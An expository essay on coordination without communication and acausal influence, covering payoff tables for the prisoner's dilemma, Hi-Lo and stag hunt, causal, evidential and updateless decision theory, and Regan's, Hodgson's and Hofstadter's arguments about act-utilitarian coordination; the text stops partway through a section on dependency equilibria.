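# Acausal influence and coordination without communication: why agents whose choices plainly affect each other still fail to coordinate

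## Three ways in which two decisions can be connected

Coordination without communication is the problem of agents who gain by fitting their choices together but cannot communicate before they choose. In the standard example, two people must meet in a city and neither can call the other. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) sets the example in New York. Each person knows about the meeting and knows that the other does too, but nobody has told them where to meet, and they have no prior understanding about it.

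Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet in New York City but can't communicate. For each place Ben might go, Ann knows that she will meet him by going there and miss him by going anywhere else. But neither knows where the other will go. Each will go wherever they expect the other to go, which depends on where they think the other expects them to go, and so on. Schelling described this regress using the example of a man who loses his wife in a department store. He held that people often escape it by using a focal point, an option that stands out so that each expects the other to choose it.

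A separate debate, mostly among philosophers and decision theorists, concerns *acausal influence*, the claim that one agent's decision can bear on another's with no causal path between them, because the two decisions are correlated or come from the same reasoning. The two debates are easy to confuse. Ann's act can plainly affect Ben without the pair having all they need to coordinate, and it can affect him even if she cannot communicate with him. Both are possible because Ann's decision can be connected with Ben's in three different ways.

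A *payoff effect* is the causal effect of one agent's act on what the other agent gets, given what the other agent does. Ann's act has a large payoff effect on Ben because, if he is at Grand Central, whether he meets her depends on whether she goes there too. The definition holds the other agent's act fixed because Ann's act can greatly affect how Ben's evening turns out without affecting where he spends it.

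One agent's decision has *choice influence* when it bears on which option another agent chooses. Most choice influence is causal, as when Ann talks Ben into something, or Ben sees her set off and follows. Acausal influence, if there is such a thing, is choice influence without a causal path.

*Communication* is a signal that reaches the other agent before it chooses. It is the usual means of causal choice influence, but a signal can arrive without changing anything, since Ben may not believe what Ann tells him. Communication can also occur without a payoff effect. Ann can change what a friend in Lisbon watches by ringing him to recommend a film, even though how she spends her own evening makes no difference to his.

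Two of the four cases in the table use the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse.

| Case | Payoff effect? | Causal choice influence? | Acausal influence claimed? | Communication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben must meet and cannot call | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy in the next room | Yes | No | Yes | No |
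| The same dilemma against a copy in another universe | No; the payoffs need restating | No | Yes | No |
| Ann and Ben must meet and have telephones | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

So far, the acausal column only records a claim that some theorists make. The entry for Ann and Ben is "No" because nothing in their case makes them reason alike. If they were copies of each other, the entry would change. The payoff effect is the same with or without telephones, so whatever a call does for Ann and Ben, it doesn't give them more power over each other's payoffs.

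### The next room and the next universe

Suppose Ann and an exact copy of her sit in separate rooms. Each can take one dollar for herself or have two dollars sent to the other. Each ends with two dollars if both send and one dollar if both take. If only one sends, the sender ends with nothing and the other with three dollars. Sending is cooperating and taking is defecting. In this table and the later ones, the row player's payoff comes first.

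| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and her copy both choose before anything passes between the rooms, so neither woman's decision can cause the other's. Each decision does cause part of what the other woman receives.

If the copy is in another universe, no dollars can cross, so taking is worth 1 and sending is worth 0 whatever the copy does, and there is no longer a dilemma. The dilemma returns only if the payoffs include something in the other agent's universe that each agent cares about. For example, each agent could spend the afternoon either resting, which is worth 1 to her, or planting a tree. If each also values a tree in the other's universe at 2, the four payoffs are the same as before: 2 each if both plant, 1 each if both rest, 3 for resting while the other plants, and 0 for planting while the other rests.

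The philosopher Leslie (1991), for example, imagined a double in the other half of the universe who is bound to do whatever he does. Leslie could then get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He called this "quasi-causing" and was clear that it is not true causation.

The restated payoffs have a different meaning from the dollars. Ann's tree gives her copy nothing that the copy will ever see or hear of, but it does make the world as a whole better by the copy's ranking. This could be called a payoff effect. The "No" in the table means only that nothing reaches the copy.

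Writers on acausal trade, a supposed deal between agents who have no causal contact, often use a single phrase to rule out both communication and causal effects. In December 2020, the Effective Altruism Forum's definition (Pablo, MichaelA and Gertler, 2020) required only that the agents could predict each other's decisions accurately enough, which ordinary trading partners often can too. MichaelA added text in March 2021 to distinguish acausal from causal trade, and the definition came to require agents who "cannot causally communicate or affect each other". Copies in adjoining rooms meet only half of this requirement, because they cannot communicate but each can give the other two dollars.

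The same slip appears in accounts of the dilemma itself. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) describes the players as "causally isolated" just after a table in which each player's utility depends on the other's move. The description is false if it means that neither player can affect the other's utility, though it is harmless if it means only that neither move can cause the other.

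The philosopher David Lewis (1979) was more careful. In his version, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other doesn't take their own thousand. Lewis noted that whether I get my million is causally independent of what I do now and depends entirely on what you do. So each of us greatly affects the other's payoff, but neither causally affects the other's choice.

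In a short post, *“Fully” acausal trade*, Stuart Armstrong distinguished between two standard examples of acausal trade, one with an agent's copy in the next room and the other with a copy in another universe. The agent interacts with the copy in the next room after both have decided, but never interacts with the copy in the other universe. The distinction mattered to Armstrong because a method he had devised for breaking acausal trade worked on the copy in the other universe but failed on the one in the next room. He proposed keeping the term "acausal trade" for both cases and reserving "fully" acausal trade for agents whose futures never interact.

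Two readers of the post raised opposite objections. One thought the next-room case is mostly not acausal, because the prospect of real interaction dominates it. The other thought the underlying phenomenon is exactly the same in both cases and only the circumstances differ. The second reader is right about choice influence, because neither case contains a causal path from one decision to the other, and a theorist who claims acausal influence over one copy has the same grounds for claiming it over the other. But the first reader is right that the prospect of interaction matters. If Ann expects to face her copy over lunch, with the chance of thanks or revenge, the payoffs should include those prospects, and the game may then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

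### Four games and two kinds of failure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

A player's *best reply* is the act that gives her the highest payoff, given what the other player chooses or what she expects the other player to choose. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of acts that are best replies to each other, so neither player could have gained by changing her own act alone. In the dilemma, defecting is the best reply to both cooperation (3 rather than 2) and defection (1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

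The meeting in New York has a different structure. Reduced to two options, it becomes a *pure coordination game*, in which the players gain only by matching and every match is equally good. In Schelling's example, two people each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same one.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. If each player chooses by tossing a coin, they match half the time.

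*Hi-Lo* differs from this only in that one match is better than the other for both players. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, trace the game to Schelling and the name to Michael Bacharach, who used it in talks and manuscripts in the mid-1990s.

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

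The best reply to either choice is to match it, so matching on High and matching on Low are both equilibria, even though both players prefer matching on High. In a third equilibrium, the players randomize. If each chooses High with probability 1/3, the other expects a payoff of 2/3 from either option and has no reason to change. Two players who do this fail to match four times in nine, and on average they get less than they would from matching on Low every time.

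The *stag hunt* adds a safe option. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag by working together, or each can catch a hare alone. Gold and Colman use the numbers below, which come from the game theorist Robert Aumann.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter who goes for hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if the other also hunts hare, perhaps because they sometimes chase the same animal. Stag is the best reply to Stag (9 against 8) and Hare is the best reply to Hare (7 against 0), so both matches are equilibria, as in Hi-Lo. Unlike in Hi-Lo, the two choices differ in risk, because a hare hunter gets at least 7 and a stag hunter can get 0.

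Changing one payoff turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, though the two games look alike and people often treat them as one problem. The economist Jean-Robert Tyran showed this in an encyclopedia entry, *Coordination Failure*. In his stag hunt, two players who both choose B get 2 each, anyone who chooses A gets 1 regardless of what the other does, and a player who chooses B alone gets 0. Raising the payoff for choosing A against a B-chooser from 1 to 3 produces the dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the stag hunt, a player who was certain that the other would cooperate by choosing B would want to cooperate too, but in the dilemma she would want to defect by choosing A, unless she also thought that her own choice bore on the other's.

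Players can fail in these games in two ways, and in everyday speech people call both "coordination failure". In *miscoordination*, each player would have done better with a different act, given what the other did. Ann and Ben miscoordinate if she goes to Grand Central and he goes to the Empire State Building, and so do two Hi-Lo players if one chooses High and the other Low. In an *inferior equilibrium*, each act is a best reply to the other, but another pair of acts would be better for both players. Two hunters who both hunt hare are in an inferior equilibrium. Tyran uses "coordination failure" only for an inferior equilibrium and "miscoordination" for the failure to reach any equilibrium.

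After a miscoordination, either player would wish to have chosen differently once they learned what the other had done. In an inferior equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. If one hunter leaves his hare for the stag while the other keeps hunting hare, his payoff falls from 7 to 0. Tyran's examples include the bank run, in which each depositor is right to withdraw because the others are withdrawing, though all would be better off if everyone had left their money in. He attributes the problem to uncertainty about what others will do. The depositors have no conflict of interest over which equilibrium is better.

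| Game | Equilibria (leaving out chance mixtures) | Can the players miscoordinate? | Can they reach an inferior equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect–Defect | No | Yes, and it is the only one |
| Pure coordination | Heads–Heads, Tails–Tails | Yes | No |
| Hi-Lo | High–High, Low–Low | Yes | Yes, Low–Low |
| Stag hunt | Stag–Stag, Hare–Hare | Yes | Yes, Hare–Hare |

The dilemma gets a "No" for miscoordination because a player who defects against a cooperator has no regrets. Only the cooperator does.

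### Three decision theories

Decision theories differ over how an agent should use its beliefs about the other player. Most of them tell the agent to weigh each possible outcome by a probability and to choose the act with the highest total:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \text{ if } A)\; U(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

Here *A* is an act, the *S*ᵢ are possible states of the world, such as "the other player cooperates", and *U* is the value of the outcome. The dispute is about what "if *A*" means.

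Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. "If A" has a causal meaning in CDT, so if an act cannot causally affect the other player's choice, the agent assigns that choice the same probability whichever act it considers.

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it. EDT weights each state by the ordinary conditional probability P(*S*ᵢ | *A*), so an act can raise a state's weight by being evidence for it without causing it. Gibbard and Harper distinguished EDT from causal decision theory in 1978, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, and described the expected value used in EDT as an act's news value and the one used in causal decision theory as its efficacy.

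In the case of Ann and her copy in the next room, let *p* be the probability Ann assigns to the copy cooperating. For CDT, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is. EDT instead uses the probability that the copy does the same as Ann, given her act. If that is 90 per cent for either act, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so Ann should cooperate. If the probability of a match is below 75 per cent, EDT recommends defecting too. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) draws the same contrast for agents who never interact. Such agents will not cooperate with one another if they are causal decision theorists, but evidential decision theorists could if they believed they would probably reach the same decision.

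Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of an algorithm that may be running in several places. In Wei Dai's original proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent considers what would follow from each possible output, wherever its program or a logically equivalent one runs. It then ranks the results using the beliefs it held before it observed anything.

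An agent using version 1 of UDT chooses an action for the input it has received, while an agent using version 1.1 chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every input it might have received. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a coin flip. The agent sees the result and chooses between 10 and 20 dollars, but it gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, chooses differently. These payoffs are ten times those of Hi-Lo. A version 1 agent will choose 10 if its prior beliefs lead it to expect 10 from the simulation. A version 1.1 agent always takes 20 because it settles both choices at once.

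## The view that each agent should choose the best reply to what it expects

Ben will do the same thing this evening whether or not Ann goes to Grand Central, so Ann can treat his choice like the weather. She estimates how likely he is to go to each place and picks the act with the best expected outcome. This is causal decision theory applied to games, and also the conventional account of a rational player in game theory.

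An agent who rejects this view must sometimes choose an act that she expects to turn out worse than another available one, which is hard to justify if her choice can't change the other agent's. The view doesn't assume that people are selfish, since the payoffs can measure anything the agent cares about. It also often gives a definite answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is the best reply whatever the other player does, so a causal decision theorist doesn't need to predict what the other player will do.

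*Act-utilitarianism* is a version of this view in moral philosophy. It holds that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, thought the best argument for the theory had always been a rhetorical question: shouldn't an agent always do the act that will have the best consequences in the circumstances? The circumstances include what everyone else does, so an act-utilitarian in a game looks for a best reply, with the good of everyone as the payoff.

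### The threshold and the missing belief

In Hi-Lo, let *p* be the probability that the other player chooses High. Choosing High is then worth 2*p* and choosing Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better whenever *p* is above 1/3. More generally, if the better match pays *a*, the worse match pays *b* and a mismatch pays nothing, a player should go for the better match when

$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

The formula is correct, but it is only useful to a player who already has a value for *p*.

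In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the economist Sugden illustrates this with two footballers. A has the ball and can pass left or right, and B must run left or right to meet the pass. They have no time to communicate. The chance of a goal is 10 per cent if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and zero otherwise. By the formula, each should go right if he thinks the chance of the other going right is above 10/21, or about 48 per cent.

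Sugden then imagines a team meeting the day before, at which the coach tells both men to go right. A asks why he should, and the coach says that they have the best chance of a goal if they both do it. A objects that going right is only good for him if B does it too. The coach points out that B is in the room and has heard the same advice. A replies that he knows this, but the coach hasn't given B a reason to go right either.

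A has made no mistake by the standard of best replies, though he sounds obtuse and most real footballers would go right. He asked what he should do given his expectations about B, but the coach kept telling him what the two of them should do.

### The regress

Ann would naturally base her expectation on Ben's rationality. In Hi-Lo, she knows that he will choose High if he thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that she will. So she needs to know what he expects of her, and she is back in Schelling's regress. Hayward, in *Doing Our Best?*, describes the same problem in moral life, where my options depend on what other people will do, and many of them are also working out what they ought to do.

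Reasoning through more levels of belief doesn't help, because the same condition recurs at every level. Suppose Ann expects Low, thinks Ben expects Low from her, thinks he thinks she expects it from him, and so on without end. These beliefs are consistent with each other, and each choice is the best reply to the belief behind it. The same is true of an endless chain of beliefs in High, so common knowledge that both players are rational rules out neither chain.

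Ann controls only half of the outcome, and Ben controls the other half. Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, gives the contrasting example of a driver behind a slow truck. Whether it would be good for the driver to accelerate depends on whether she also changes lanes, but she has both the pedal and the wheel, so she can decide on both together.

Game theorists sometimes try to stop the regress by assuming that every game has a single rational answer. Sugden describes this as belief in an "authoritative book" that gives one recommendation for each game and that every player accepts. Its recommendations would have to be Nash equilibria, since otherwise a player who knew them would want to do something else. But a book that recommended Low to both players would pass this test as well as one that recommended High. Many such books are possible, and it is hard to show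 that any of them deserves its authority.

In 1975 the philosopher David Gauthier proposed adding a Principle of Coordination, under which each player should do his part in an equilibrium if it is better for everyone than all the others. The principle is consistent with choosing best replies, and it solves Hi-Lo if everyone follows it. Sugden objects that Gauthier never derived it from best-reply reasoning. A player who doubts that the other will follow the principle has no best-reply reason to follow it himself.

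### Whiff and Poof

Regan's central example involves no conflict of interest and no ignorance about what the acts do, so neither can explain a failure to coordinate in it. Whiff and Poof are the only two agents in the moral universe, and each has a button. Both care about the value of the whole outcome, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
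|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If *p* is the probability that Poof pushes, pushing is worth 10*p* to Whiff and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*), so he should push if *p* is above 0.375.

Regan's question was about objective rightness, which depends on what Poof does and not on what Whiff believes. This makes his result stronger. Suppose neither man pushes. If Whiff alone pushed, the total would fall from 6 to 0, so he does right by not pushing, and the same is true of Poof. Both have satisfied act-utilitarianism, yet the total is 4 units lower than if both had pushed. Neither would have had a reason to change even if he had known for certain what the other was doing. Regan called the theory "indeterminate" in such cases because the men satisfy it whether both push or neither does, even though the second outcome is worse.

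J. L. Mackie, defending act-utilitarianism, argued roughly that both agents should obviously push, because rational people of goodwill who know the facts, and know all this about each other, will choose the acts that lead to the best outcome. Regan agreed that pushing is obvious in some sense, but objected that Mackie never used the act-utilitarian principle in his argument, and that two people also satisfy that principle if neither pushes.

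An appeal to symmetry does not solve the problem either. The argument would be that the theory must require the same act of both agents, since they are in the same position, and that the best act for both is pushing. Regan changed the numbers so that the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. The best they can do by acting alike is then 3. But when both push, each could have raised the total to 4 by not pushing, so neither has satisfied the theory.

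Whiff, knowing nothing about Poof, could instead treat Poof's pushing and not pushing as equally likely. Pushing is then worth 5 to Whiff and not pushing 3, so if both men reason this way, they both push and get 10. Regan replied that this success is luck. Suppose the total is 5, instead of 0, when Whiff pushes alone. With even odds, Whiff compares 7.5 for pushing with 3 for not pushing, and pushes. Poof compares 5 for pushing with 5.5 for not pushing, and doesn't push. They get 5, which is less than they would get if both pushed or neither did.

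They also couldn't keep to even odds if each knew how the other was reasoning. Whiff would know that Poof wasn't going to push, so he wouldn't push either. Poof would know that Whiff was going to push, and would push too. If both switched at once, they would get 0.

### Revising beliefs step by step

Perhaps agents should settle their beliefs gradually rather than all at once. In *dynamic deliberation*, an agent starts with provisional probabilities, calculates which act looks best, shifts the probabilities towards that act, and repeats the process until nothing changes. Hunter's *Act utilitarianism and dynamic deliberation* (1994) examined whether this method could solve coordination problems for act-utilitarians who know each other to be act-utilitarians. Hunter interpreted their theory in terms of subjective expected utility, so he asked what agents should do given their beliefs, whereas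 Regan had asked which acts are in fact right. He concluded that even dynamic deliberation is not enough, and that its failure points towards a moral theory along rule-utilitarian lines, in which people follow rules chosen for their general effects.

In Whiff and Poof's original game, suppose it is common knowledge that each starts by giving the other a 30 per cent chance of pushing. Pushing is then worth 3 and not pushing 4.2, so both become less inclined to push, and each knows this about the other. When the chance falls to 20 per cent, the values are 2 and 4.8, and the chance keeps falling until neither pushes. If they had started at 50 per cent, the same procedure would have led both to push, an outcome worth 10. Deliberation makes their beliefs settle, but the result depends on whether they started above or below 37.5 per cent, and the procedure doesn't determine where they start.

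### Regan's proof

Regan then proved that no amendment of the usual kind could repair act-utilitarianism. He considered theories that judge whether an agent has done what it should only by which act it picks from a list like "push" and "don't push", not by how it decided.

Regan wanted a theory with two properties. First, any agent who satisfies it does the best it can in its circumstances, including what others do. Act-utilitarianism has this property by definition. Second, if everyone satisfies the theory, together they produce the best result that any pattern of behaviour could. Regan called a theory *adaptable* if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. An adaptable theory has the second property because the group may be everybody, and the first because, if one member could do better by changing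 only his own act, the group could have done better too.

The proof supposes that some theory T is adaptable and judges acts alone, and derives a contradiction from Whiff and Poof:

1. Suppose Poof doesn't push. T must permit Whiff at least one of his two acts, or it would require the impossible. Because T judges acts alone, doing a permitted act is all it takes to satisfy T.
2. Anyone who satisfies T does the best he can in his circumstances. With Poof not pushing, the best Whiff can do is not push, for 6 rather than 0. So not pushing is the only act T can permit him.
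3. Whiff therefore satisfies T if he doesn't push while Poof doesn't push. By the same argument, so does Poof.
4. If neither pushes, then, both satisfy T. The result is 6, although they could have had 10.
5. So universal satisfaction of T doesn't guarantee the best joint result, and T isn't adaptable after all.

The argument relies on no part of utilitarianism beyond the two properties, and it works in many other games with an inferior equilibrium. It shows that no theory that judges acts alone can have both properties. Such a theory can require everyone to push no matter what, but then Whiff must push even when Poof won't, and they get 0.

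The solution is to require something besides the act. Regan showed that this is possible with a silly rule under which each man, if the other doesn't push, must not push either and must think of a higher number than any the other thinks of. Two people can't both satisfy that rule by not pushing, since each would need the higher number. His serious proposal was that agents should first identify who is willing to cooperate and then do their part in the best plan for that group. But not every decision procedure would solve the problem if added. Both men could use a procedure that infallibly identified the act required by act-utilitarianism, and still not push.

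When the philosopher Richard Chappell posted a summary of Regan's argument on LessWrong, a reader fairly objected that a decision theory should be judged by the results of agents who systematically compute what it recommends and do it, rather than those who merely happen to conform to it, partly because other agents will form expectations about them. Chappell agreed that following a theory is different from conforming to it, and took this to be Regan's point. In the comments on the original post, *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), he had also restated the problem in terms of expectations. Two act-utilitarians who each know only that the other satisfies act-utilitarianism might expect each other to push, or might equally expect each other not to. The reader's objection doesn't apply to this version, because these agents do compute what the theory recommends and lack only a definite expectation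 about what the other will do.

### Could utilitarians make promises?

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson had made the more drastic charge that truth-telling and promising would be impossible in a society of rational act-utilitarians who all knew this about each other. Sugden credits him with first noticing what is paradoxical about Hi-Lo.

His argument, as Piper (1978) sets it out in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, is a version of the regress. A promise to do something makes doing it more useful only if the other person now expects it more. But she knows that the promiser will do whatever is most useful, so she has reason to expect it more only if the promise has made it more useful. The promiser knows this about her, she knows that he knows it, and neither has an initial reason to think the promise has changed anything.

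David Lewis answered Hodgson with an example of two act-utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one, who do good only if they press the same colour. Lewis argued that everything Hodgson stipulated is consistent with their telling the truth whenever it is best for the other to have true beliefs. If they do, a message about which button one has pressed is worth believing. Allan Gibbard used the example of two people who have agreed to play tennis, each of whom will turn up only if the other is likely enough to. If they both know that people in their society have kept such agreements, each has a reason to go. Gibbard added that people who had just converted to act-utilitarianism would sometimes keep agreements to teach others what to expect.

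Piper replied that Lewis and Gibbard had both assumed the expectation they needed to derive. Hodgson had asked how practices like truth-telling and promise-keeping could arise among act-utilitarians at all, so they could not assume a habit of truthfulness or a history of kept agreements. In a later chapter, *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, she argued that no precedent could be established in such a society. She also thought Lewis and Gibbard had made the problem too easy by allowing only two options. Someone who has "agreed" to play tennis might go to the courts or stay at home, but he might also walk the dog, break a window or do a headstand.

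The second of these points seems to be a mistake, or at least a distraction. Piper allowed that two fully rational people with two options could coordinate, since each would expect the other to replicate his reasoning. But the difficulty already arises for Whiff and Poof, who have only two options.

Her first point is right, but what it shows depends on how strong a claim Lewis and Gibbard were making. Hodgson had said that act-utilitarians *cannot* coordinate in this way. One consistent case in which they do is enough to refute that, and Lewis and Gibbard were entitled to add facts to construct one. They would not be entitled to add them if they were trying to show that act-utilitarians are bound to succeed. Regan drew the same distinction. He thought that critics had refuted Hodgson, and that some of them had then appeared to claim more.

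Regan found a similar gap in Hodgson's argument about punishment. Imagine a dictator, Rex, whom everyone knows to be an act-utilitarian, and a fixed number of occasions for crime. Punishing the last crime would deter nobody, so Rex won't punish it. Everyone knows this, so punishing the one before can't deter anybody either, and so on back to the first. But each step assumes that people's expectations about Rex stay the same whatever he does. If they did, punishment would be pointless and he would be right not to punish. The argument fails if an unexpected punishment can lead people to expect another.

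### The objection that they could just talk

A commenter on Chappell's post raised the objection most people think of first. If Whiff and Poof can communicate, they have more options than the table shows. One of them can say "let's both push" and then push, which has the highest expected value. If they can't communicate, they may miss the best result, but they have acted properly and simply lacked the opportunity to coordinate.

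Part of Regan's answer was that people often can't talk first, and that when the gain is small, an agreement may be more trouble than it is worth. But he also considered the case where talking is no trouble. Suppose Whiff and Poof agree to push their buttons. Whiff should then keep the agreement if Poof will, and break it if Poof won't. Both men satisfy act-utilitarianism if they both keep the agreement, and also if they both break it, so they face the same game as before they talked.

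The natural response is that the agreement makes each agent expect the other to push, and in real life it surely does. Mackie imagined two English speakers about to collide on the pavement, one of whom calls out "Go to your left!" He thought the other would do so, since both only want to get past. Regan admitted that he would go left too, but said this was because he and Mackie live in a world where people already use words to communicate. In a world without that practice, he argued, he would have better reason to think that Mackie was enjoying the sensations in his throat.

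Act-utilitarians may not be able to build up the practice of keeping agreements by keeping them one at a time, because whether it is best to keep an agreement also depends on what others do. Keeping one may help to maintain trust if most people keep theirs, but if hardly anyone does, it may achieve nothing except a mismatch on that occasion.

So the objection is right about most real agents, who grew up among people who usually mean what they say. But it relies on a signal, and without one the best-reply view may leave them at 6. Less obviously, when a signal does help, it works through a belief about how people respond to signals, which the best-reply view doesn't provide.

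### If I push, he will push

One more argument for pushing is meant to work without any outside facts. Whiff reasons that if he pushes, pushing will be the right thing for Poof to do. Poof is an act-utilitarian, so he will do the right thing, and the result will be 10. If Whiff doesn't push, then by the same reasoning Poof won't either, and the result will be 6. Whiff concludes that he should push.

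Regan thought this confused the claim that Poof in fact does the right thing, given what Whiff does, with the claim that Poof *would* do the right thing whatever Whiff did. Whiff needs the second claim, but nothing in the case supports it, because Poof can't see what Whiff is doing. If neither pushes, Poof has done the right thing, but he might not have pushed even if Whiff had.

Regan used the term "perfect act-utilitarian" for an agent of whom the second claim is true, and showed how much such agents could do. Suppose a thousand people live under a tyrant who will fall if 500 of them rise up together. If fewer rise, they will die for nothing. Suppose also that they are all perfect act-utilitarians and that nobody rises. If any one of them, call him Spartacus, rose, the others would do the right thing given that he had risen, so 499 of them would rise too. Spartacus is therefore wrong to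 stay at home.

Regan accepted that this reasoning is valid if we grant that there can be many such people. But on this reasoning, each person's choice settles the choices of hundreds of others who can't see him, while their choices settle his. Regan wrote that if this isn't the claim that each person can cause what the others do, it is difficult to see what else it might be.

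## The view that correlated decisions give influence over the other agent

Whiff's argument that Poof will push if Whiff does works only if their choices are connected, and the only connection Regan could think of was causal. Hofstadter (1985) proposed another in *Metamagical Themas*. He argued that equally rational people who face the same problem will reach the same answer, so each should choose assuming that all will choose alike. He called this *superrationality*.

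Hofstadter compared the prisoner's dilemma to long division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither affects the other. If the girl first gets 49 and then corrects it, she will also change her mind about what the boy wrote, without thinking that his answer changed when hers did. Hofstadter thought the prisoner's dilemma also has a single rational answer. If it does, rational players will either all cooperate or all defect. Each does better if all cooperate than if all defect, so he concluded that each should cooperate. He thought this was true even if the other players' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes, because the reasoning that now leads the last player to cooperate has already led the others to do so.

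Hofstadter argued that a player who works all this out should not count on defecting while everyone else cooperates, because the others are just as able to think of that. A player who finds the argument for defecting convincing should expect them to find it convincing too.

The comparison with arithmetic also shows where the argument is weakest. The girl writes 39 because it is the right answer, not because she would like everyone to write it. A game theorist can accept that all rational players will choose alike and still say that they will all defect, because defecting is the best reply to whatever the others do. On that view, comparing universal cooperation with universal defection is like comparing a world where the answer is 39 with one where it is 49. Hofstadter conceded that it was misleading to say the players could "pick" between the two. The acausal view is easier to defend if it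 relies only on how likely the other player is to choose as I do, without assuming that there is a single right answer.

### Newcomb's problem, twice over

In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. The opaque box contains a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since nothing they do now can change what is in the opaque one. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box, since people who do so usually get the million.

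Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The prediction can come after the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. The million doesn't even have to depend on an actual prediction, only on a process that could have been used to make one. The best such process would be to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what it does, and the most available replica of a prisoner is the other prisoner. So "I get my million if the predictor expects me to leave my thousand" becomes "I get my million if you leave your thousand", which is Lewis's version of the dilemma.

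Lewis showed that EDT can recommend leaving the thousand even if the other prisoner is a poor replica of the agent. It does so if the agent's average probability of a match, taken over her two options, is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 50.05 per cent.

### How much correlation each game needs

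Ann's dilemma with her copy, where the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, has a much higher threshold of 75 per cent. To see why, let *q* be the probability that the other player does the same as Ann, whichever option she takes. Cooperating is then worth 2*q*. Defecting is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*. EDT therefore recommends cooperating when

$$2q > 3 - 2q, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \tfrac{3}{4}$$

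Lewis's formula gives the same result. Ann always gains 1 by defecting, and the other player's cooperation is always worth 2 to her, so *r* is 1/2.

The same calculation for the other games gives these values:

| Game | First option | Second option | What EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate: 2*q* | Defect: 3 − 2*q* | Cooperate if *q* is above 3/4 |
| Stag hunt (9, 8, 7, 0) | Stag: 9*q* | Hare: 8 − *q* | Stag if *q* is above 4/5 |
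| Hi-Lo | High: 2*q* | Low: *q* | High if *q* is above 0 |
| Pure coordination | Heads: *q* | Tails: *q* | Nothing |

In Hi-Lo, the best-reply theorist needed to know how likely the other player was to choose High. On the acausal view, any positive *q* favours High, provided *q* is the same for both options. That assumption fails if Ben will choose Low nine times in ten whatever Ann does. Her chance of matching him is then 10 per cent with High and 90 per cent with Low, so High is worth 0.2 and Low 0.9, and EDT recommends Low, as CDT does.

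In a pure coordination game, EDT gives neither Ann nor the other player a reason to prefer heads or tails, even if *q* is 99 per cent. If they are near-copies, they will probably match anyway.

### Equilibria with correlated acts

Game theory ordinarily excludes *q*. Spohn and Radzvilas point out in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* that a Nash equilibrium treats causally independent choices as evidentially independent too, so a player's own choice gives her no evidence about anyone else's. In *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), Spohn dropped the assumption of evidential independence to make cooperation rational in a dilemma played once.

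A *dependency equilibrium* assigns a probability to every combination of acts. The requirement is that any act *a* to which it gives a positive probability must be at least as good for the player as any alternative *b*, when she evaluates each act by what the other player probably does given that act:

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(a,s) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s \mid b)\,U(b,s)$$

For example, suppose the probability is 3/8 that both players cooperate, 3/8 that both defect, and 1/8 for each of the two mismatches. If one player cooperates, the other does too with probability 3/4, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.5. Defecting has the same expected payoff, so this is a dependency equilibrium.

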